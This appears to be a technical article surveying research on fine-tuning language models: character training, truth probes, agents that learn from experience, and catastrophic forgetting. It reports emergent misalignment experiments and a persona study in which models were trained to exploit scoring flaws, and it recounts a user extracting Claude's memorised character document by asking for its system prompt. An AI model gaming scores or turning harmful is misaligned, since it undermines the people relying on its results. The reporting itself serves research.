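A model could speak like Darwin, know his life and avoid mentioning DNA while still treating Victorian science as wrong. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether this happens with 15 characters. Ten were historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five were character types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Claude Sonnet 4 answered the same 300 questions in the role of each character, and the researchers trained a separate rank-64 adapter for Llama 3.3 70B on each set of answers, with three passes over the data.

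When asked about their name, birthplace, occupation and similar details, the fine-tuned models answered in character 98.4 per cent of the time. On broader questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, a judge gave them 86.8 out of 100 for staying in character. Models given only a prompt scored 100 per cent on the identity questions but 59.0 on the broader ones. The fine-tuned models had the same kind of prompt during the test, so the 98.4 per cent is not evidence that the adapter had stored a biography.

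To test belief, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 120 false statements per character that the character would have accepted. One of Darwin's is that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Another 120 are false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier like the one Allen-Zhu and Li trained on a model's internal state. The researchers recorded this state, h, at a chosen layer of the network at the end of 800 true and 800 false statements unrelated to the characters, and fitted a list of weights w and a constant b so that s = w·h + b is high for the true ones and low for the false ones. They rescaled the result:

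score = (s − average s for false statements) / (average s for true statements − average s for false statements)

An average false statement therefore scores 0 and an average true one scores 1. After training, the characters' mistaken beliefs scored 0.43, a rise of only 0.05. True statements that the characters would have accepted scored 0.86. Most of the 0.43 was there before training, perhaps because an outdated theory sounds more plausible than an ordinary falsehood. The rise was 0.04 in Qwen 3 8B.

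The researchers also put each mistaken claim into the conversation as the model's own previous statement, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The Llama models defended the claim 14.2 per cent of the time. In a separate test, their answers to a related question relied on the claim 34.5 per cent of the time.

Although the prompt for Darwin describes him as modest and ready to admit uncertainty, playing a modest character can't be the main reason the models backed down, since they defended true claims from the character's era 64.9 per cent of the time. They often withdrew the false claim while still speaking as the character. When a false claim was one the character would have rejected, they defended it only 0.5 per cent of the time, so the role did have some effect on what they would defend.

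### Training that goes deeper

Sturgeon and colleagues compared these results with two other kinds of training. One was Open Character Training, with a constitution for each historical character. The other produces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

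| Training | Rise in probe score | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others because the misaligned model's statements were about different things. The rise of 0.28 comes from statements that denied historical atrocities or praised people responsible for them. The researchers ruled out the amount of training as the explanation, because a character model trained with the same recipe and number of examples changed less. The misaligned Llama gave harmful answers to only 6 per cent of open-ended questions, so a model can change a good deal internally while most of its answers look normal.

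The paper describes the 0.12 for Open Character Training in one place as the rise for mistaken beliefs, and in another as the difference between that rise and the one for matched falsehoods. The figure comes from layer 30. At layer 56, which the researchers consider more reliable, the difference is 0.20. The change in behaviour was clearer, with these models denying modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original Llama did.

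The gap between the two kinds of character training may come from the context in which the model learned. Sturgeon and colleagues trained the 300 answers together with a prompt that names the character, so the model could learn them as things to say when playing Darwin. Open Character Training pushes the model away from its own ordinary answers. An experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fits this explanation. The researchers first trained a model to write under a persona prompt exactly as it would by default, then trained new behaviours under the same prompt, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. In all nine conditions, the behaviour spread further beyond the prompt than it did without the first step. With a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the measure of how far the scoring exploit stayed confined to the training persona fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

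### What a truth probe can show

A probe can show that a model's internal state still separates true statements from false ones while the model says something false. In this study, that is good evidence that playing Darwin did not erase modern science. The probe's scores also had some connection with whether the model defended a claim. It defended claims that scored one standard deviation below average about 7 per cent of the time, and claims one standard deviation above average about 27 per cent of the time.

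A probe can't show that the model uses the information it detects when answering. A high score may also reflect something that usually accompanies truth, such as plausibility or how often similar sentences appear in print. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this and use "belief" only as shorthand for the probe scores and test results together.

Fine-tuning can also change the direction in the network that separates true from false. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after Open Character Training. The researchers therefore fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model, but a new probe may not measure quite the same property as the old one. After Open Character Training, modern facts scored lower on the new probe, but the original probe did not confirm the change, so the models'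 denials of modern facts are the better evidence here.

The statements were all about subjects such as science, medicine and history. Nobody tested whether a model treats "I sailed on the *Beagle*" as true of itself, or whether it would defend a false memory of its character's life. Sturgeon and colleagues note that other researchers have implanted more durable false beliefs by training models on synthetic documents.

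### From a few facts to a whole person

Character training can also happen by accident. Betley and colleagues, as summarised by Sturgeon and colleagues, trained a model on archaic bird names, and it then behaved like someone living in the 1800s on other subjects too. In another version of this "weird generalization", they trained a model on harmless biographical facts that fit one person, and it adopted that person's whole persona, including views that none of the facts mentioned.

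A plausible explanation is that gradient descent can lower the loss on such facts either by teaching the model each one separately or by making it more likely to write as a person for whom they are all true. If the model already learned about that person in pre-training, a small change in the weights may be enough to make it write as them, and that change also affects every other answer.

Later work by Berczi and colleagues got the same effect without any training, by putting the facts in the prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated this with their 15 characters, using questions and answers that never named the person:

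| Facts in the prompt | Answers that adopted the person's identity |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 25.1% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% |

Results for individual characters varied widely around the averages. The model adopted the identities of the more famous characters 80 to 100 per cent of the time, but never adopted those of some obscure ones. The facts seem to direct the model to a person already represented in its weights. Ana isn't represented there, so a few facts about her might instead direct it to a type, such as a well-travelled younger sister, and it could fill gaps in her diary with whatever suits that type.

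How far a persona spreads may be partly predictable. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned five models and measured how often the persona appeared on questions like the training data (p) and on different ones (q). The two rates often followed a simple rule:

Φ⁻¹(q) = a + c·Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The constants a and c describe a straight line, so a developer could measure the persona on familiar questions and estimate how strongly it would appear elsewhere. When the researchers trained only a few layers at a time, the line for unsafe personas was steeper if those layers were early in the network.

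### The document that Claude could recite

In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 turned out to have memorised a long text about its own character. On the day the model was released, a user named Richard Weiss asked it for its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that the output mentioned a section called "soul_overview". Weiss eventually recovered about 14,000 tokens describing Claude's values and how it should treat users.

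Models often invent such documents, as Gizmodo notes in *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'*. Weiss at first thought this one might be invented, but when he regenerated the answer ten times, the only difference was one missing parenthesis. For example, if a model is inventing a 200-token passage and each token has a 90 per cent chance of matching the previous version, the chance that the whole passage matches is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. If the model has memorised the passage and each token has a 99.99 per cent chance of matching, the whole passage will match 98 per cent of the time.

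This argument only works if the model's output can vary between samples. At a temperature of 0, a model can repeat an invention word for word. Other people obtained identical passages in their own conversations, which is useful evidence because an invented text would probably have come out differently there. Even so, agreement between samples only shows that the text is stable in the weights. A model that learned a distorted version of a sentence in training could repeat the distortion every time.

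Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning. She added that the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate, but that most were "pretty faithful". The source of the text is therefore known, but any particular sentence could still be wrong. According to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character*, Weiss had several copies of Claude jointly reconstruct the full version. This method can remove random errors but not errors that all the copies share.

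Opus 4.5's document is somewhat longer than the longest passages that Xu and colleagues' adapters learned to recite. Opus 4.5 also recalled it much better than Pink and colleagues' models recalled novels, which they had trained on only five times. Anthropic has not published how many times Opus 4.5 trained on the document.

Anthropic published an official constitution for Claude in January 2026, but it does not allow a reliable line-by-line check of the recovered text, because a difference could be either an error in the model's memory or a revision by Anthropic. Askell had said in December that the document was still changing, and the published version has more than 35,000 tokens, according to Willison (2026) in *Claude's new constitution*, or two and a half times as many as the recovered text.

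The opening of the recovered text, for example, says Anthropic's mission is to develop AI that is "safe, beneficial, and understandable", while Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says it is to make sure that the world gets safely through the transition to transformative AI. Anthropic may have rewritten the sentence, or Opus 4.5 may have reconstructed the recovered version from other descriptions of the company.

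*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to train models directly, to create synthetic training data and to rank answers. If Anthropic used the earlier document similarly, Opus 4.5 may have been trained on many different wordings of that document's ideas and blended some of them into its recitation. To measure the errors, someone would have to compare the recitation with the exact version that Anthropic used to train Opus 4.5 and count the sentences that the model dropped, changed or added.

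## Training agents on their own experience

Suppose an agent books ferry tickets on a website. It enters the date as 4/3/2026 and gets an error, then enters 2026-03-04 and gets a ticket. The log of that session records an episode, and someone could condense it into a fact: this site wants the year first. It has become procedural memory if the agent types the year first on its next booking, with neither the log nor a note in its prompt. This takes five steps:

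1. A program records the session as a trajectory: what the agent saw at each step, what it did, and what came back.
2. The program or a person selects the useful trajectories and removes or corrects bad steps.
3. The program turns them into training examples. Each example pairs a situation with the text the model should produce, such as the right action.
4. Training updates the weights, usually those of an adapter.
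5. The developer tests the agent on new tasks without the record in the prompt. Otherwise the agent could succeed simply by reading it.

The second step matters even when a session ends well. The ferry log includes the wrong date, so training on every action in it would also teach the mistake.

### Imitation

The simplest training example is a situation followed by the action that worked, with the loss computed only on the action. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this method on expert demonstrations as its baseline. Llama 3.1 8B completed 25.0 per cent of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, with only a prompt, and 80.5 per cent after this training. In a simulated web shop, its success rate rose from 0 to 47.3 per cent.

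A developer can use an agent's own successful runs in the same way. In both cases, the training data shows only what happens after good actions. If the agent makes a mistake that no demonstration contains, it reaches an error page it has never learned to handle and can make further mistakes.

### Distilling a prompted model

Context distillation starts from an agent that already does well with notes in its prompt. The prompted model acts as the teacher. The student is the same model without the notes but with an adapter, and training brings its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. A common loss at each token is

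L = Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v. The loss is zero when the two agree on every token. An ordinary training example gives only the token that came next, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens the notes made more or less likely.

This extra information can make a large difference. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of training in a system that remembers users' preferences. Accuracy was 85.5 per cent when the model was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, and 61.2 per cent when it was trained on the reference answers alone. In *Route to Remember* (2026), which gives each user an adapter, distillation reached 59.9 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 36.9 per cent.

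Those tests concern what users said, and the evidence for agents' skills is weaker. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a successful attempt at the same task or, if there was none, feedback on the failed attempt. This distillation had mixed effects when added to agents that already kept past attempts in the prompt. If a mistaken note changes what the teacher does, the student also copies that behavior.

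### Learning from consequences

Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to learn from their own actions where no reliable score is available. For example, a website may accept a form without showing whether every field was right, but it always returns a page. Their "early experience" methods use that page as training data. At each step of an expert demonstration, the model proposes several other actions, and a program runs them and records the results.

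In the first method, implicit world modelling, the model learns to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and action a:

L = −Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

For the ferry site, the model would learn to predict the error message that follows a badly formatted date. The researchers then train the same model to imitate the expert. In the second method, self-reflection, the model sees the results of the expert's action and of an alternative, and writes an explanation of why the expert's choice was better. The researchers then train it to produce the explanation followed by the expert's action.

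These are success rates for Llama 3.1 8B in five of the eight environments:

| Environment | Imitation | World modelling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| TravelPlanner (trips with constraints) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop (shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

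Both methods beat imitation in all eight environments and with all three models in the main comparison, using the same number of training steps. In the web shop, both beat imitation trained on all the demonstrations while using only an eighth of them. Self-reflection helped most with planning under constraints, and world modelling did well where the environment reacted predictably.

The methods still depend on experts, because every alternative action branches off from an expert demonstration. Self-reflection also relies on the expert's action being the better one. When Zhang and colleagues tried many alternatives per step, some also led to success, and the benefit levelled off. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reran world modelling without experts by letting the model attempt each task four times and taking examples from the highest-scoring attempt. Exploring wrong actions is safer in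 a simulator than on a real ferry site, where the agent might buy a ticket by mistake.

### TMEM: writing to the weights during a task

Early experience changes a model before deployment. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba and Peking University, describes TMEM, a method that changes the model's weights in the middle of a task. The agent works normally until its context reaches a limit of between 4,096 and 12,288 tokens, depending on the benchmark. The agent is then prompted to write question-and-answer pairs about the facts, plans, preferences and lessons in the session, with more pairs if the session contains more useful information and none if nothing is worth keeping.

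The program trains an adapter on these pairs for five passes, then empties the context. The agent continues with the altered weights but no text from the earlier session. When the context fills again, training resumes from the current adapter, so the updates accumulate.

Each update has few training steps, so Ren and colleagues made the adapter easy to train. It has rank 6 and covers only the feed-forward blocks in the last four layers. Ordinary LoRA starts with a random matrix A. TMEM instead sets A using a singular value decomposition, which breaks the original matrix W into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly W responds to each. A holds the six strongest directions, and training changes only B. With Qwen3-4B, replacing a random A with this one raised the share of exactly correct answers on one benchmark from 22.3 to 25.5 per cent. Training A as well as B brought almost no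 further improvement.

The baselines were an agent without lasting memory, one that rewrote a text summary as it went, and one that retrieved stored notes. LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S ask about long conversations, and the search tasks combine four or eight questions in one job. Their scores are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, based on the words that an answer shares with the correct one. CL-Bench tests whether a model can apply new material, and its scores are percentages of tasks solved. All the results below are for Qwen3-8B:

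| Benchmark | No memory | Summary | Retrieval | TMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 18.5 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 26.8 |
| LongMemEval-S | 3.5 | 31.7 | 29.0 | 41.9 |
| Search, four questions | 19.3 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| Search, eight questions | 17.9 | 22.9 | 23.5 | 25.1 |
| CL-Bench | 32.2 | 32.2 | 28.7 | 33.9 |

TMEM's lead is large only on LongMemEval-S. On CL-Bench, it amounts to about five of the 289 tasks Ren and colleagues selected because a larger model could at least partly solve them. CL-Bench is the only one of these benchmarks with a category for carrying out procedures. The others mostly test whether the agent can recall or find facts, so TMEM's results are better evidence about mid-task memory than about skill.

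The form of the training text made the biggest difference. On LongMemEval-S, Qwen3-4B scored 10.4 after training on the raw session, 35.4 on a free-form summary and 41.2 on question-and-answer pairs. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model can learn to recite a text without being able to answer questions about it. However, as in Back and colleagues' experiments, the test consists of questions, which favours training on question-and-answer pairs.

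Ren and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to improve the base model. This training treats writing the pairs as an action. If the adapter trained on an agent's pairs helps it answer correctly later, the reward makes the agent more likely to write such pairs again. TMEM gained 5.1 points on LoCoMo from this stage, compared with 2.6 for summaries and 2.8 for retrieval. On LongMemEval-S, TMEM gained 4.9 points and the other two gained 3.3 each.

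With Qwen3-4B, a LongMemEval-S episode took 6.6 seconds using TMEM, 5.1 using summaries and 15.3 using retrieval. But TMEM needed 23 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the other two methods needed about 13.

### TIMA and RPMem

*TIMA* (Sui, Fu and colleagues, 2026) updates its memory after every turn, without writing questions and answers first. The agent's weights stay frozen. A separate, smaller module based on Qwen2.5-1.5B reads the task and the latest step and produces eight memory tokens, which are lists of numbers that the agent takes in along with its prompt. After each turn, training adjusts the module so that its memory tokens make the agent's latest reasoning and action more probable. The system keeps a bank of these modules and picks the one whose past tasks most resemble the new task.

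That loss reinforces whatever the agent just did, right or wrong. To limit the damage, TIMA discards about half of the turns, those on which the agent was unsure of its words. This filter also reduces catastrophic forgetting, but it can keep turns on which the agent was confident and wrong.

With Qwen2.5-7B, TIMA averaged 61.3 per cent on six benchmarks of mathematics, code and question answering, compared with 48.4 for the plain model. It still averaged 56.9 with updates during the tasks switched off, so about two thirds of the gain came from the system as the researchers had prepared it beforehand, using 300 successful runs per benchmark. On ALFWorld, TIMA completed 78.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 76.3 for MemGen, whose memory module stays fixed after training, and 51.8 for A-Mem, a text memory.

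RPMem writes once per session and needs no training at that point. Zhao and colleagues trained a network in advance, for an estimated 338 hours of GPU time, to convert any session into a block of numbers q_t. A second network, the gate, merges this block with the existing memory h:

h_t = z·h_(t−1) + (1 − z)·q_t

The gate sets a separate z for each number in the memory. A value near 1 keeps the old content, and a value near 0 replaces it. A decoder then turns h_t into an adapter. With 64 sessions stored, an update took 0.043 seconds, and the memory was no larger than after the first session. Replacing the gate with a plain average of the adapters lowered accuracy on PERMA, a benchmark of user preferences, from 85.5 to 54.2 per cent.

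The model scored 72.5 per cent on PERMA with the whole history in its prompt. But Zhao and colleagues had trained the gate on other users from the same benchmark, an advantage the prompted model did not have. None of RPMem's three memory benchmarks tests skills.

| System | What it writes | When | How an error carries forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMEM | Question-and-answer pairs, then an adapter | When the context fills | A false answer alters the model that writes the next pairs, and the original text is gone |
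| TIMA | Changes to a small side model | After every turn | A confident mistake becomes more likely on similar tasks, though the starting modules stay intact |
| RPMem | A fixed-size block of numbers, decoded into an adapter | After every session | A misread session blends into the memory and fades only as later sessions replace it |

The last column contains inferences from the three designs, not measurements.

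### Agents that keep their experience as text

Many agents improve without any change to the language model. *Learning on the Job* (2026) traces this approach through Reflexion, in which an agent criticises its own attempts; Voyager, which builds a library of working code; and ExpeL, which extracts written lessons.

*Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stores each task in a case bank, along with its plan and whether the plan worked. For a new task, it gives the planner the most similar cases, including failures. The case bank raised F1 from 59.9 to 66.6 on a collection of seven question-answering datasets. It added between 4.7 and 9.6 points on three datasets that had contributed no cases.

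Memento also beat agents with trained weights, the best of which scored 51.8, but the comparison is unequal because Memento used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini while the trained agents used Qwen2.5-7B. The case bank's effect was also small in another experiment. Without it, accuracy rose from 78.7 to 84.5 per cent over five rounds. Accuracy ended at 84.9 per cent with the case bank, or 85.4 per cent when a small trained network chose the cases.

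*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReMe, a memory that stores short lessons, each with a description of when to use it. The agent retrieves five lessons at the start of a task and rewrites them to suit the task. With Qwen3-8B, this raised the success rate from 40.3 to 45.2 per cent on BFCL-V3, a test of tool use, and from 15.0 to 24.7 per cent on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Averaged over both benchmarks, Qwen3-8B with ReMe came close to the larger Qwen3-14B without memory. Two other text-based memory systems made Qwen3-8B worse on AppWorld, so keeping notes is not enough by itself to improve an agent.

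### Text and weights on equal terms

Mirtaheri and colleagues ran the fairest comparison. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. Every version of the agent got the same tasks in the same order and learned only from its own attempts and the feedback on them. The researchers scored the agent on each task before it could learn from that task, so the score measured what it had learned from earlier tasks.

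Without any learning, the agent succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. Keeping past attempts in the prompt raised this to 49.4 per cent, more than any method that changed only the weights. The highest score, 51.6 per cent, came from combining this with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely.

In the logs, agents that had past attempts in the prompt looked up less information because they already knew the environment, but they often failed to inspect the current problem or check their work. Training with GRPO appears to have partly restored these habits. When a habit is in the weights, the agent doesn't have to retrieve and follow a note that says "check your work", and the habit takes up no space in the prompt.

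*No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing an agent's weights can also help within a single task. A language model wrote progress notes during long ALFWorld tasks, and the researchers trained the agent's adapter on these notes. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate from 50.7 to 54.3 per cent. The adapter helped the agent stay on track during each task, but the researchers discarded it afterwards, so the agent gained no lasting skill.

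An agent can use past attempts in its prompt at once and in full, which suits the 21 to 44 tasks that Mirtaheri and colleagues used per environment. A much longer history would not fit, so storing experience in the weights might then be more useful. A developer can also give the text to a different model, whereas an ordinary adapter works only with the model it was trained on. RPMem, however, can transfer its memory if the developer trains a new decoder. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches by fine-tuning agents to use retrieved trajectories better.

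### When the agent's own account is wrong

Suppose the ferry agent changed the date format and the payment card in the same attempt, and its summary wrongly gives the card as the reason for success. If the error is stored as a text note, "this site refuses Visa", it misleads the agent whenever the agent retrieves the note, until someone deletes it. If the agent is fine-tuned on the summary instead, the error may show up only as a tendency to ask for another card. When a user asks what went wrong that day, the agent may confidently blame the card, reporting a false memory that came from its own summary.

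Zhang and colleagues found that training a model on unsupported explanations can make it perform worse. They had a model explain why the expert's actions were right without seeing what the alternatives led to, then trained it on both the explanations and the actions. Compared with imitation alone, success fell from 47.3 to 25.0 per cent in the web shop and from 80.5 to 74.2 per cent on ALFWorld. The actions in the training data were still correct, so the explanations caused the drop, possibly because some contained invented facts. Self-reflection, which bases its explanations on observed results, raised success to 58.2 and 85.2 per cent.

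Text memories have the same weakness. When ReMe stored lessons from every new run, Qwen3-8B scored 40.8 per cent on BFCL-V3, barely above its 40.3 per cent with no memory. Storing lessons only from successful runs gave 44.3 per cent. Cao and colleagues suggest that a single failure often doesn't provide enough information to identify its cause. However, ReMe deletes a lesson if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and succeeded in no more than half of those attempts. TMEM can't remove a single answer this way, because all the answers share one adapter.

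Errors can also compound when an agent trains on its own output during a task. Wang and colleagues found that failing agents repeat themselves early on. Training on that text makes the repeated actions more likely, which produces more of the same text. Their remedy gives each token a weight in the loss:

w = max(w_min, 1/(1 + f))

Here f is how often a phrase containing the token appeared in earlier updates, and w_min is a lower limit on the weight. A new phrase gets full weight, while one that has already appeared four times gets a weight of one fifth, unless w_min is higher. Without training, Gemma 3 12B had a success rate of 22.4 per cent on ALFWorld. After training on its own reasoning and actions, its success rate was about the same without these weights, at 22.1 per cent, and 24.3 per cent with them.

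Neither this method nor TIMA's filter checks whether a statement is true. The ferry agent's mistake about the card could pass both, because it is new the first time it appears and the agent may state it confidently. Comparing the lesson with the original log wouldn't reveal the mistake either, since the card and the date format changed together. One more booking, with the Visa card and the correct date format, would show whether the card mattered.

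## How learning new facts damages old ones

Fine-tuning can cause errors even when everything in the training data is true. A model that learns a few thousand new facts may start getting questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, on subjects the new data never mentions. For example, a model fine-tuned on Ana's diary could get worse at geography. This is a form of catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through training on new material. Researchers described it in neural networks as early as 1989.

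### Known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first sorted questions by how well PaLM 2-S, a Google model, could already answer them. They asked each question with ten different prompts and, for each prompt, recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5.

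| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The likeliest answer is right with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | The likeliest answer is right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | The likeliest answer is never right, but a sampled one sometimes is | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer is ever right | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, fine-tuned models on them, and tested the models on other questions. The models learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the known facts and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown facts from the training set made hardly any difference to this peak accuracy, so they had done almost no harm by that point.

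After 50 passes through the training data, the models had memorised all of it. For a model trained only on Unknown facts, accuracy on the HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6 per cent at its best point in training to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. For a model trained only on HighlyKnown facts, it fell from 98.7 to 98.4 per cent.

Gekhman and colleagues found that a straight line described the damage well:

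accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned so far, and U is the corresponding share for Unknown facts. If half the training set is Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6 per cent when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4 per cent when it has learned the rest too. The formula accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy. On seven kinds of question absent from training, the two coefficients were smaller in magnitude, at 3.2 and −3.0, but learning Unknown facts still lowered accuracy.

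A developer who only wants to teach a model a format can therefore stop training early. Stopping early doesn't help someone who wants the model to remember a diary, because nearly everything in a diary is Unknown.

Some forgetting happens even without Unknown facts. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained an adapter for Qwen2-7B on MaybeKnown facts alone. Afterwards, 7,144 of the 34,426 facts that had been HighlyKnown (about 21 per cent) no longer were. Some facts also change category by chance when an unchanged model is retested, but Li and colleagues checked for this and attribute a significant part of the change to training.

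### Guessing or interference?

One explanation is that the model learns to guess, because every training example rewards it for giving an answer, even when it has no basis for one. Another is that the new facts use capacity that held old ones. A third is that similar facts are stored in overlapping parts of the network, so storing one alters the other.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, which is narrower than hallucinated recall. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, such as which country a place is in, and tested it on HighlyKnown facts left out of the training set. Accuracy on these rose to 93 per cent while the model learned the question format, then fell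 to 78 per cent as it learned the Unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96 per cent.

In the main test, the model had to learn which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. After it learned a million new places, its accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 percentage points when the new places had realistic names and by about 4 when they had identifiers.

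The researchers also made two intermediate kinds by replacing one or two tokens of each name with pieces of an identifier. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal states for the invented places were to its states for real cities, using the cosine. Then they trained on 10,000 places of each kind:

| Invented places | Average cosine with real cities | Points lost on known facts |
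|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Names with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Names with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Names made from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Lack of capacity can't explain this pattern, because the model has to store a million identifiers and their countries too. The evidence against guessing as the explanation is good but less complete. Both identifiers and town names train the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places, yet only the town names do much harm. But a model can easily tell an identifier from a town name, so training on identifiers might teach it to guess only when it sees something that looks like one. If the guessing habit spreads only to similar names, it would produce the same results in the table.

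A stronger objection to the guessing account is that it doesn't explain why a model that reliably placed Milan in Italy would place it elsewhere after learning new facts. It does explain why a model answers when it has no information, which matters a great deal for questions about a user's life.

### Milan and Bergadena

Kaplan and colleagues explain the move with a simplified model of how a network stores facts. Each subject x has a key k_x, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each answer y has a direction u_y. The memory is one matrix W, built by adding up a product for every stored fact, and the score of answer y for subject x is

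s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W k_x

The model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject j and answer a, changes the matrix by

ΔW = η(u_a − ū)k_jᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. For an old subject h, this changes the score of answer y by

η · u_yᵀ(u_a − ū) · (k_jᵀk_h)

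The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, the old fact is untouched.

Now take two facts and two possible answers. The memory holds only "Milan is in Italy". The keys have length 1, Milan's key is (1, 0), Bergadena's is (0.8, 0.6), and their overlap is 0.8. The learning rate is 1 and the two answer directions are at right angles. Before training, Bergadena borrows 80 per cent of Milan's score for Italy, so the model gives Italy a probability of 69 per cent and Greece 31 per cent. One step on "Bergadena is in Greece" then moves Bergadena's scores by 0.69 each way, and Milan's by 80 per cent of that:

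| | Score for Italy | Score for Greece |
|---|---|---|
| Bergadena before | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Bergadena after | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Milan before | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Milan after | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The model has learned the new fact but now puts Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Milan would have scored 0.95 for Italy and 0.05 for Greece.

W can still store both facts. Milan's key has a zero in second place, so changing only the weights in W that multiply the second number doesn't affect Milan's output. Such a change could give Bergadena 0.2 for Italy and 0.6 for Greece. Gradient descent on Bergadena alone doesn't find this change because the loss has no term for Milan, so it makes sense to look for remedies that add one.

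With many new facts, Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of losing an old one as

P(forget h) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

where m is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival, S is the sum of the squared overlaps with all the new subjects, d is the length of the keys, and g is a decreasing function. Facts with a small lead should go first, and they did. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64 to 43 per cent, a larger drop than for HighlyKnown ones.

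The formula can't be taken literally. With the cosines measured above, a million identifiers give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places can't give more than 10,000. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but they caused a drop of 4 points and the names a drop of 10.3. Perhaps the raw cosines overstate the relevant overlap, since all place names may have something in common inside the model. The derivation also assumes that the keys don't move, but the paper's measurements show that they do. The states of known places drifted by about 11 per cent when the model learned name-like places and 5 per cent when it learned identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues offer the formula only as a guide to which facts will be damaged more, and within each experiment it ranks them correctly.

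### Overwritten facts or misdirected attention

*How do language models learn facts?*, a study of small models trained on invented biographies, supports the interference account and complicates the guessing account. As soon as the models learned about the people in their training data, they also began to give confident, wrong details about people who were not in that data. This guessing appeared during the first round of training, so fine-tuning on unknown facts did not cause it.

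When the researchers fine-tuned a model on new people, its accuracy on the old ones fell sharply within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns hardly changed. A tiny network without any attention, trained on a toy version of the task, behaved much the same way. Both results suggest that the damage occurs in the feed-forward blocks, where the model stores its associations between people and facts.

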